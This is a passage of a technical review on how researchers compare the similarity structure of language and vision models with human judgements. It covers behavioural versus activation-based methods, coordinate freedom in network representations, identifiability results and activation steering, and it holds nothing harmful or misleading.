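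The Qwen2-VL vectors came from the last layer of the part that processes images, which comes before the language part that produces the answer. The additional resemblance to human judgements could arise in the language part, so the result doesn't show that the answers misrepresent the network as a whole. The Llama vectors came from the last layer, but Schiekiera and colleagues found the best match in a much earlier layer when a prompt focused on the word.

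Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) also used choices alone in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, although they studied 77 open models whose hidden states they could have recorded. They asked each model 35,000 times which of two objects was more similar to a third. From the answers they placed 128 THINGS objects in a 30-dimensional space for each model, then measured how well that space could be rotated and rescaled to match the human one. They say they didn't use activations because no general method works across model families to identify which part of a network carries its knowledge of meaning, and because giving people and models the same kind of test makes the comparison fairer.

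Instruction tuning predicted a close match with people better than any other property of the models, including their size. The same pattern appeared with 213 emotion words. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brings a model's representations closer to those of humans. But their data could also mean that tuning mainly makes a model better at the task. If a model often fails to follow the question, its choices are noisy, and the space fitted to them will resemble the human one less even if the hidden states are the same. In line with this, models that scored higher on a separate test of following instructions also matched people better (correlation 0.68). Recording hidden states before and after tuning would help separate the two explanations.

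Researchers can also calculate "odd-one-out choices" from a model's activations, without asking it any questions. For *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), researchers simulated 20 million choices by a vision network this way. They took the activations for three images, calculated the dot product of each pair and counted the pair with the largest dot product as the most similar, which left the third image as the odd one out. Dimensions fitted to these choices therefore describe the network's activations directly.

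| Study | Source of the similarities | What the dimensions describe |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, main analysis | Answers of two closed models | Behaviour |
| Studdiford and colleagues | Answers of 77 open models | Behaviour |
| *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment* | Activations of a vision network | Internal states |

This difference is easy to overlook when researchers combine results. For example, Ramidi and Scharp count both the judgements that Du and colleagues collected and studies that compared internal vectors as evidence of a shared geometry.

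### Whether one model gives one structure

If a model's answers reflect a single stable representation, different tasks should recover roughly the same structure. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. The researchers collected lists of features, choices of which of two items was more like a third, and similarity ratings for pairs of items. The people who listed features were Dutch-speaking Belgians, and those who did the other tasks were Americans. For each task, the researchers placed the 30 items in a space. They then calculated how much of the variation in distances between items in one space was explained by the distances in another.

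| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | less than 50% |
| Choices and ratings | 72% | less than 50% |

Suresh and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 might have no coherent core of concepts behind its answers. The evidence comes mostly from its ratings. GPT-3's feature lists and choices agreed with each other as well as people's choices and ratings did, so the model may just have been poor at rating similarity on a seven-point scale. The items also fall into two very different groups, tools and reptiles. Any task that separates them will produce much the same large distances, so tasks agree more easily than they would on a more varied set. GPT-3's internal word vectors explained 66 per cent of the variation in the space from its feature lists, but the split between tools and reptiles raises that figure too.

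Later work shows that the task still matters, for more than one reason. The gap between forced choice and free association comes largely from how much each task measures. Studdiford and colleagues report that two ways of asking about triplets, each with its own fitting method, gave comparable structures, so closely related tasks can agree. But changing a few characters in a prompt can change which similarities a model reports, as happens with numbers. None of these studies repeats the three-task comparison with newer models, so they cannot show whether the gap between GPT-3 and people has closed.

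### Shared dimensions and human choices

Researchers can use vision models to study which parts of a network's internal structure human choices would reveal. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, recorded the activations of 162 vision models for 22,248 photographs of the THINGS objects. For each model, they calculated the similarity of every pair of photographs from the activations and factorised the resulting table into 50 non-negative dimensions, much as in the analysis that found 35 dimensions in human choices. They then matched each dimension with its closest counterparts in the other 161 models and scored how consistently it reappeared.

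For each model, the researchers tested how well the more widely shared half of its dimensions and the more model-specific half predicted people's odd-one-out choices. The shared half was right 42 per cent of the time and the model-specific half 37 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The difference between the halves was statistically reliable, but both were far less accurate than the roughly 68 per cent agreement between people. Models whose dimensions were more widely shared overall also predicted people's choices better, with a correlation of 0.76.

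Model-specific dimensions contributed just as much to a model's similarity answers as widely shared ones. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the model's table of similarities. The loss had almost no relation to how widely other models shared the dimension. Human raters who looked at the photographs scoring highest on each dimension could find no common theme in 78 per cent of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most shared.

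Agreement with human choices is therefore a poor test of whether a recovered dimension matters inside a network. A researcher who kept only the dimensions that are easy to name and that predict human choices would find real structure but discard much of what determines which images the network treats as alike. This study could find the model-specific dimensions because it used activations. For language models, the regression on held-out nouns suggests that similarity answers recover little of the corresponding structure.

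### Numbers as quantities and as strings of digits

Numbers are a useful test case because they can be compared in two obvious ways, as quantities or as strings of digits. The numbers 199 and 200 are almost the same quantity but share no digits, while 100 and 200 differ in only one digit. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Llama 3.1, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, which took a million questions per model.

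They tried to reproduce the ratings from two distances. The edit distance is the smallest number of digits that one has to change, add or delete to turn one number into the other. The numerical distance is

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

with a tiny constant added to each number so that zero has a logarithm. One minus this distance is Shepard's exponential curve applied to a line on which numbers lie at their logarithms. It also equals the smaller number divided by the larger.

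| Pair | Edit distance | Smaller number divided by larger |
|---|---|---|
| 199 and 200 | 3 | 0.995 |
| 100 and 200 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 785 and 791 | 2 | 0.992 |
| 785 and 685 | 1 | 0.873 |

On average over the six models, numerical distance alone explained about 61 per cent of the variance in the ratings, edit distance alone explained about 21 per cent, and the two together explained 73 per cent. Changing the notation in the prompt shifted this balance, but both distances still contributed. When the prompt wrote numbers in the form int(200), a programmer's notation for a whole number, edit distance alone explained about 16 per cent. With str(200), the notation for a string of characters, edit distance alone explained about 31 per cent, and numerical distance still explained 41 per cent.

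For numbers with the same number of digits, the edit distance usually equals the number of positions where the digits differ, which is a count of distinctive features. The ratings therefore combine a one-dimensional space with a list of features. We can't tell from the ratings whether the model has two descriptions of a number and combines them when it answers, or has one description that already combines them. If we replace edit distance with the count of differing digits, each component is a squared Euclidean distance in some space, and so is any weighted sum of the two. A single Euclidean map with enough dimensions could therefore reproduce the combination exactly.

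Marjieh and colleagues looked for evidence of the two components inside the smaller Llama 3.1 model. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model gave its rating, and trained two linear probes on it. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights chosen to predict a quantity. They trained one probe to predict the numerical distance between the two numbers and the other to predict the edit distance, using 9,500 pairs for each. The table shows how the probes' outputs at layer 25 correlated with each distance over 250,000 pairs.

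| | Numerical distance | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for numerical distance | 0.917 | 0.393 |
| Probe for edit distance | 0.527 | 0.650 |

The hidden state therefore contains more than the rating. If it held only the rating, every linear probe would return the same values apart from scale, and the two probes could not have such different patterns of correlation. The ratings alone could not have shown this. However, the probes describe the model's hidden state for a pair of numbers at the moment of answering, not how it represents each number individually. They also show that the information is available, but not that the model uses it to produce the rating.

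A third experiment gives a reason for caution about the ratings themselves. The models had to choose between two test tubes when the required one was unavailable. If the required concentration was 785 parts per million, for example, the options might be 685 and 791. The right answer is 791, but 685 shares more digits with 785.

| Model | Variance in ratings explained by edit distance alone | Wrong choices, three digits | Wrong choices, five digits |
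|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 0.02% | 0.41% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 11% | 11.38% | 19.04% |

GPT-4o almost never made this mistake, while the larger Llama made it in about one case in nine. The similarity ratings suggested the opposite, because digits affected GPT-4o's ratings more. The word "concentration" shows that the digits stand for a quantity, and GPT-4o apparently used that context much better. A similarity rating measures how a model compares numbers when nobody has said what they are for, so it can mislead a researcher about what the model does when their purpose is clear.

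An analysis of ratings can also miss a component that nobody thought to include. Suppose a model also placed the last digit of each number on a circle, with 9 next to 0. It would then treat 500 as closer to 511 than to 515, because 1 is next to 0 on the circle and 5 is opposite. The edit distance is 2 for both pairs, and the ratios are 0.978 and 0.971, so the two distances in the regression barely distinguish them. The circle's effect would be part of the 27 per cent of the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. The two probes would not reveal it either, because each detects only the distance it was trained to predict.

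## Do a model's internal vectors have one correct distance function?

A researcher with access to a model's hidden states still has to choose how to measure the distance between them. Most choose cosine similarity, as Schiekiera and colleagues did when they compared hidden states with a model's answers. But at some points in a network, an engineer can change the cosines without changing any of the outputs.

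### Three vectors and a readout

The last step of a language model is a linear readout, which scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of the final vector with that word's weights. If three inputs produce the final vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a word with the weights (2, 1) gets scores of 2, 1 and 3.

An engineer now multiplies the first coordinate of every vector by 3 and divides the first weight of every word by 3. The vectors become (3, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1), and the word's weights become (0.67, 1). Every score stays the same because the two changes cancel.

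| | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the third vector with the first | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Cosine of the third vector with the second | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Distance from the third vector to the first | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from the third vector to the second | 1 | 3 |
| Scores for the three inputs | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |

In the original network, the third input is equally similar to the first and second inputs. In the stretched network, it is much more similar to the first input. Stretching the second coordinate instead would make it more similar to the second input.

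Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, gives the general rule. If h is the vector, W the readout weights and D any matrix that has an inverse, then

Wh = (WD⁻¹)(Dh).

Euclidean distance between the transformed vectors equals a different distance between the original ones, so choosing coordinates and choosing a distance function are the same decision. This is an example of Anderson's construction, in which a change in the process compensates for a change in the representation.

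Cain applied such changes to small trained networks without altering their predictions. In one that classified handwritten digits, the cosine between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average, and about eight of an image's ten nearest neighbours remained in its top ten. In a network that classified photographs, a stronger distortion gave 37 per cent of the images a different nearest neighbour.

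### Where normalisation restricts the freedom

The cancellation is exact wherever a linear map directly follows the vector, as it does after a language model's last normalisation layer. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Tripling the first gain and dividing every word's first readout weight by 3 reproduces the example, as long as the model does not also use the readout weights to encode its input words.

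If vectors are stretched before a normalisation layer, changing the later weights usually can't compensate. Suppose the stretch triples the first coordinate. RMSNorm without gains turns both (1, 0) and its stretched version, (3, 0), into (1.41, 0). It turns (0, 1), which the stretch doesn't change, into (0, 1.41). But it leaves (1, 1) as it is and turns the stretched version, (3, 1), into (1.34, 0.45). No change to the later weights can correct this third vector without changing the results for the other two.

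Rotation doesn't have this problem, because it leaves a vector's length unchanged. The layers of a language model all read from and add to one vector per token, called the residual stream. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) describes the changes to this stream that preserve the model's output in RMSNorm models whose gains have been moved into the neighbouring weights. An engineer can rotate or reflect the whole stream and multiply it by one positive number. None of these changes affects the cosine between two vectors.

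Which coordinate changes are allowed depends on the architecture. LayerNorm, an older kind of normalisation, also subtracts the mean of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, therefore allows only rotations that preserve this direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that engineers can avoid this restriction by rewriting a LayerNorm model as an RMSNorm model. If they leave RMSNorm's gains in place and the gains differ, they can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, according to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026).

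Cosines in the residual stream are therefore safer than cosines at the readout, but other measurements there can still depend on the axes. Karasan studied parallel analysis, a method for counting the dimensions in a set of hidden states. It compares the variance along each main direction with the variance that remains after shuffling every coordinate separately, so the benchmark changes when the axes rotate. In one test, changing the axes changed the count in 1,141 of 1,200 cases, even though the variances along the main directions stayed the same.

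The distance function is less constrained inside the attention layers, where the model compares a "query" vector from one token with "key" vectors from others by taking dot products. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that stretching the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys along it by the same factor leaves every dot product unchanged. The cosine between two keys can therefore change while the model computes the same function. A common way of encoding word order allows fewer of these changes but doesn't rule them all out.

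Even in the residual stream, where cosines are preserved, cosine may be the wrong measure. It counts all directions equally, while the output of later layers may depend strongly on some directions and not at all on others. Two hidden states could then have a low cosine even though the rest of the network computes the same output from both.

### Training can fix what the outputs leave open

Training can favour one set of vectors over others that give the same outputs. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, show this for a simple linear model of the kind that recommends films. It gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from their dot product. If X is the table of past choices, and A and B are the matrices that the model learns, two common training objectives are

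‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖² and

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors.

The first objective penalises only the product ABᵀ. Multiplying a dimension by 3 for users and dividing it by 3 for items can change the cosines between items but not the predictions or the penalty, so those cosines are arbitrary. When the model has as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. The second objective penalises the two sets of vectors separately. If a dimension contributes 1 to each sum of squares, its penalty is 2λ, and the same rescaling raises this to (9 + 1/9)λ. Only one scaling minimises the penalty, so the cosines are unique.

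Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable scalings of the same solution gave very different patterns of cosines. The second objective's penalty makes the cosines unique, but its designer did not choose it to measure similarity, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines match similarity in meaning. They suggest training directly on cosines, or computing cosines from the model's predictions instead of its internal vectors.

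*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) extends the analysis to networks with a hidden layer. Its main network multiplies the input by a matrix W₁ to get the hidden vector, then multiplies that vector by W₂ to get the output. The paper describes every pair of matrices that reaches the lowest possible training error, and distinguishes four classes of such pairs.

| Class of solution | What it also minimises | Similarities between hidden vectors |
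|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed by the training data |

Here X contains the training inputs. In the last two classes, the hidden vectors can still be rotated or reflected, which does not affect their similarities. The two classes generally fix different similarities, but these coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

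A network that has to reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) shows how the selection works. It could copy them into the hidden layer and then copy them out. It could also use the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), and have the second layer subtract the second coordinate from the first. Both solutions give the same outputs, but in the second the cosine between the hidden vectors is 0.71 instead of 0, and the sum of squares ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² is 6 instead of 4.

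Noise in the inputs affects the two versions equally, because they compute the same overall map. Noise in the weights harms the second version more, because it is multiplied by larger hidden vectors and output weights. Robustness to weight noise determines the hidden similarities, because the expected error grows with the same sum of squares. Braun and colleagues prove that neither robustness to input noise nor good performance on new data determines them.

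This matters when researchers compare two networks by representational similarity analysis. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random among solutions with the same outputs. The correlation between two networks fluctuated unpredictably if either came from one of the two unconstrained classes. It stayed constant if both came from constrained classes, but it was imperfect when those classes differed, even though the networks computed the same function. Neither a low nor a high correlation therefore shows whether two networks compute the same thing.

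A non-linear network's hidden activations can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues altered a trained digit classifier so that its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while every training image kept its predicted class. They also added hidden units whose outgoing weights were zero. These units cannot affect the output, but they are included in any similarity computed from the whole layer.

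Trained language models are far less arbitrary than this, because separately trained ones share much of their geometry. The results for linear networks suggest that this agreement may come partly from what training favours, such as small weights, and not only from the function the models compute.

One objection to this line of argument is that training produces one particular set of weights, so the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model a researcher actually has. Yao and colleagues accept this, but a researcher who wants to claim more than that about the geometry has to show that it recurs across training runs.

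### What models with equal outputs must share

Models with the same outputs cannot have completely unrelated final vectors. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that, under certain conditions, an invertible linear transformation relates them. A short calculation shows why. A language model turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. If f(x) is the final vector for a text x, and g(y) is the readout vector for a word y, then for any reference word y₀

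log P(y | x) − log P(y₀ | x) = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)).

Two models with the same probabilities agree on the left side, so they also agree on the right. Suppose both have d dimensions. Choosing d words gives d equations, which we can write as Lᵀf(x) = L̃ᵀf̃(x), where the columns of L are the differences g(y) − g(y₀) and the tildes mark the second model. If L has an inverse, then

f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L̃ᵀ f̃(x).

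The same matrix converts the second model's vectors into the first's for every text. The theorem's diversity condition makes this possible by requiring that the differences between readout vectors span all d dimensions and that the final vectors do too.

A linear transformation preserves straight lines, parallel lines and the number of dimensions. So if the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman" in one model, it is parallel in the other too. The transformation can change angles and distances, as it did when the engineer stretched the three vectors. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the findings that linear networks can have equal outputs but different similarities.

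In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Then only the parts of the vectors that affect the probabilities have to match, up to a linear transformation. For example, if every readout vector has a zero in its third coordinate, the third coordinate of the final vectors never affects a prediction and can take any value. Lines that are parallel in one model may therefore be parallel in the other only within the parts that affect the probabilities. They also show that, under further conditions, several such linear properties hold either in all the models with a given set of probabilities or in none of them.

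The theorems assume that the probabilities are exactly equal for every text, which is not true of separately trained models. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) examines the approximate case, and Karasan cites it for the conclusion that nearly identical probabilities do not guarantee similar representations. One reason is that the vectors depend on the logarithms of the probabilities. If two models give a rare word probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, the probabilities differ by less than 0.0001, but their natural logarithms differ by 4.6.

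Testing for a linear relationship also requires more items than dimensions. If a researcher compares two models with 4,096 dimensions on 1,000 nouns, and each model's vectors for those nouns are linearly independent, then an invertible linear map between the two sets always exists. Finding one would therefore not be evidence that the models represent the nouns similarly.

### Choosing angles from concepts

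The probabilities don't determine the angles between vectors, so a researcher who wants to use those angles needs another principle to fix them. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose one based on concepts that can vary independently. For example, "king" can change to "queen" without changing language, to "roi" without changing gender, or to "reine" by changing both. They call such concepts causally separable and require their directions to be perpendicular. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, because a word cannot undergo both changes at once.

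An inner product is a generalised dot product, and it determines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues estimate theirs, the causal inner product, from the covariance matrix C of all the model's readout vectors:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v.

Suppose the readout vectors are (0, 0) for "king", (1, 0) for "queen", (1, 1) for "roi" and (2, 1) for "reine". The gender direction is (1, 0) and the language direction is (1, 1), so their ordinary cosine is 0.71. The covariance matrix C has variances of 0.5 and 0.25 and a covariance of 0.25. If we use the inverse of C to compute the inner product of the two directions, we get 4 − 4 = 0, so they are perpendicular. Stretching the readout vectors also changes C, which cancels the effect of the stretch on the inner product, so this result does not depend on the coordinates.

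The formula assumes that knowing a random word's gender barely helps predict its language. If the vocabulary lacked "reine", the two concepts would no longer be independent across words, and the cosine would be 0.5. The principle also doesn't determine the relative lengths of the concept directions or, therefore, how much a difference in gender counts relative to a difference in language. In d dimensions, perpendicularity leaves d numbers free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1 for convenience.

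Finding that concepts are perpendicular is also weak evidence that the inner product is right. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same pattern appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so almost any pair looks perpendicular.

The choice of inner product still affects the similarities a researcher measures. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) reports that, in all 17 models it covers, concept directions were less aligned than random directions with the directions in which activations vary most. An ordinary cosine between hidden states depends heavily on those high-variance directions, so a researcher may learn little about the concepts from it.

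### Measuring distance by the effect on outputs

In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue that no single inner product is adequate. They compare two final vectors by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probability distributions the vectors produce. This is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, p, where q is the second. Changing the coordinates and adjusting the readout to compensate leaves the divergence unchanged.

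Suppose a model chooses between two words, and its final vector is one number, the difference between their scores. Moving from 0 to 1 raises the first word's probability from 50 to 73 per cent, a divergence of 0.120. Moving from 5 to 6 raises it from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent, a divergence of 0.0025. The two steps have the same Euclidean length, but the first changes the model's behaviour almost fifty times as much. The divergence is not a distance in the usual sense, because it depends on direction. Moving from 1 back to 0 gives 0.111 instead of 0.120.

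This geometry has two kinds of midpoint between inputs, depending on which coordinates the researcher averages. In a model that matches text to images, averaging the vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog more probable. Averaging the probabilities instead gave a mixture of black dogs and white dogs.

The measure is well suited to the final layer, the only layer the paper covers. But it treats two texts as identical whenever the model predicts the same next word for both, even if they are about different subjects, so it may not measure what a researcher means by similarity.

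### Changing an activation

Researchers can test whether a model uses a proposed dimension by changing the hidden state along that dimension as the model runs and checking whether its similarity judgements change as predicted. This intervention gives stronger evidence of use than a probe, which shows only that the information is available in the hidden state.

In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked three models which of two objects was more like a third, and tried to make the models judge by size or by kind. They used 46 roughly round objects, 25 artefacts and 21 fruits and vegetables, whose size and kind varied independently. An orange, for example, is closer to a tennis ball in size but to a pumpkin in kind.

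One method was to ask the model in words. Another was to add a steering vector to its hidden state. This vector was the average hidden state for one set of examples minus the average for a contrasting set. For each method, the researchers fitted a two-dimensional map to 2,500 judgements and compared it with a map from people who had judged by the same criterion. The table gives the correlations for judgements by kind.

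| | Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion | Qwen 2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question, no steering | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Question asks about kind | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Steering vector for kind | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The steering vector should have brought the models' maps closer to the human map for kind, but in all three models the match was worse than with a neutral question. For size, the only intervention with a statistically significant match used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents hidden states using a small number of active features. The match was 0.56 in the smaller Gemma model, compared with 0.55 for the same model's answers to the neutral question.

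These results suggest that these particular vectors don't control similarity judgements well. The models may still have dimensions for size and kind, since the vectors could have pointed in slightly the wrong direction or disturbed other information. The models were also much more accurate when the question named the criterion, so they could use information about both size and kind.

The experiment tried to change which attribute counts rather than where an object lies. A more direct test of the distance function would move one object's hidden state along size, along kind, and along both. It would then use the effects of the single changes to predict the effect of the combined change, as Soto and Wasserman did with pigeons. As in their experiment, the conclusion would depend on the generalisation curve.

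### What a successful intervention leaves open

Even if a steering vector changes the answers, the change may have nothing to do with the proposed dimension. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) gives the example of a question with the options A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. A vector that produces more C answers might promote the concept "expected", the letter C or the last option in the list. To tell these apart, an experimenter can keep the vector fixed while changing the letters and the order of the options. In a similarity task, the experimenter would likewise need to swap the two options.

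A large steering vector can also push a hidden state outside the range the model would ever produce on its own. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) therefore includes two comparisons. One rescales the vector to the size of a naturally occurring change, and the other inserts an activation the model produced on another input. If only an unusually large vector changes the judgement, its effect is poor evidence about how the model normally makes that judgement.

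Some steering vectors can bring back the original problem, because their effect depends on the coordinates. Researchers sometimes use a probe's weights as a steering vector, but Yao and colleagues point out that probe weights and steering vectors change in opposite ways when the coordinates change. Suppose a probe in the first example has the weights (1, 1). Adding them to the vector (1, 0) gives (2, 1), which raises the word's score from 2 to 5. In the stretched network, the same probe has the weights (0.33, 1), and adding them to (3, 0) raises the score only to 3.22. The same procedure therefore has different effects on two networks with identical outputs. A difference between two hidden states doesn't have this problem. If the difference is (1, 1) in the first network, it is (3, 1) in the stretched one, and adding it raises the score to 5 in both.

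Park and colleagues (2026) solve the problem at the final layer. They average the readout vectors, weighted by the current probabilities, add the probe's weights to that average, and find the final vector that corresponds to the result. They tested this on Gemma 3 with a text ending in "to build and", trying to change the predicted verbs to their third-person forms. Adding the probe directly raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to", while their method mostly moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". They leave earlier layers, where researchers usually intervene, for future work.

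Even a perfectly controlled intervention would not determine the length of a step inside the network. If moving a hidden state by 1 changes an answer in one network, moving it by 3 has the same effect in an otherwise equivalent network that stretches that dimension threefold. A researcher can instead measure each step by how much it changes the answers, which gives the same result in both networks. But that measure depends on which questions the network is asked, because a step that changes many answers about size may change none about kind.
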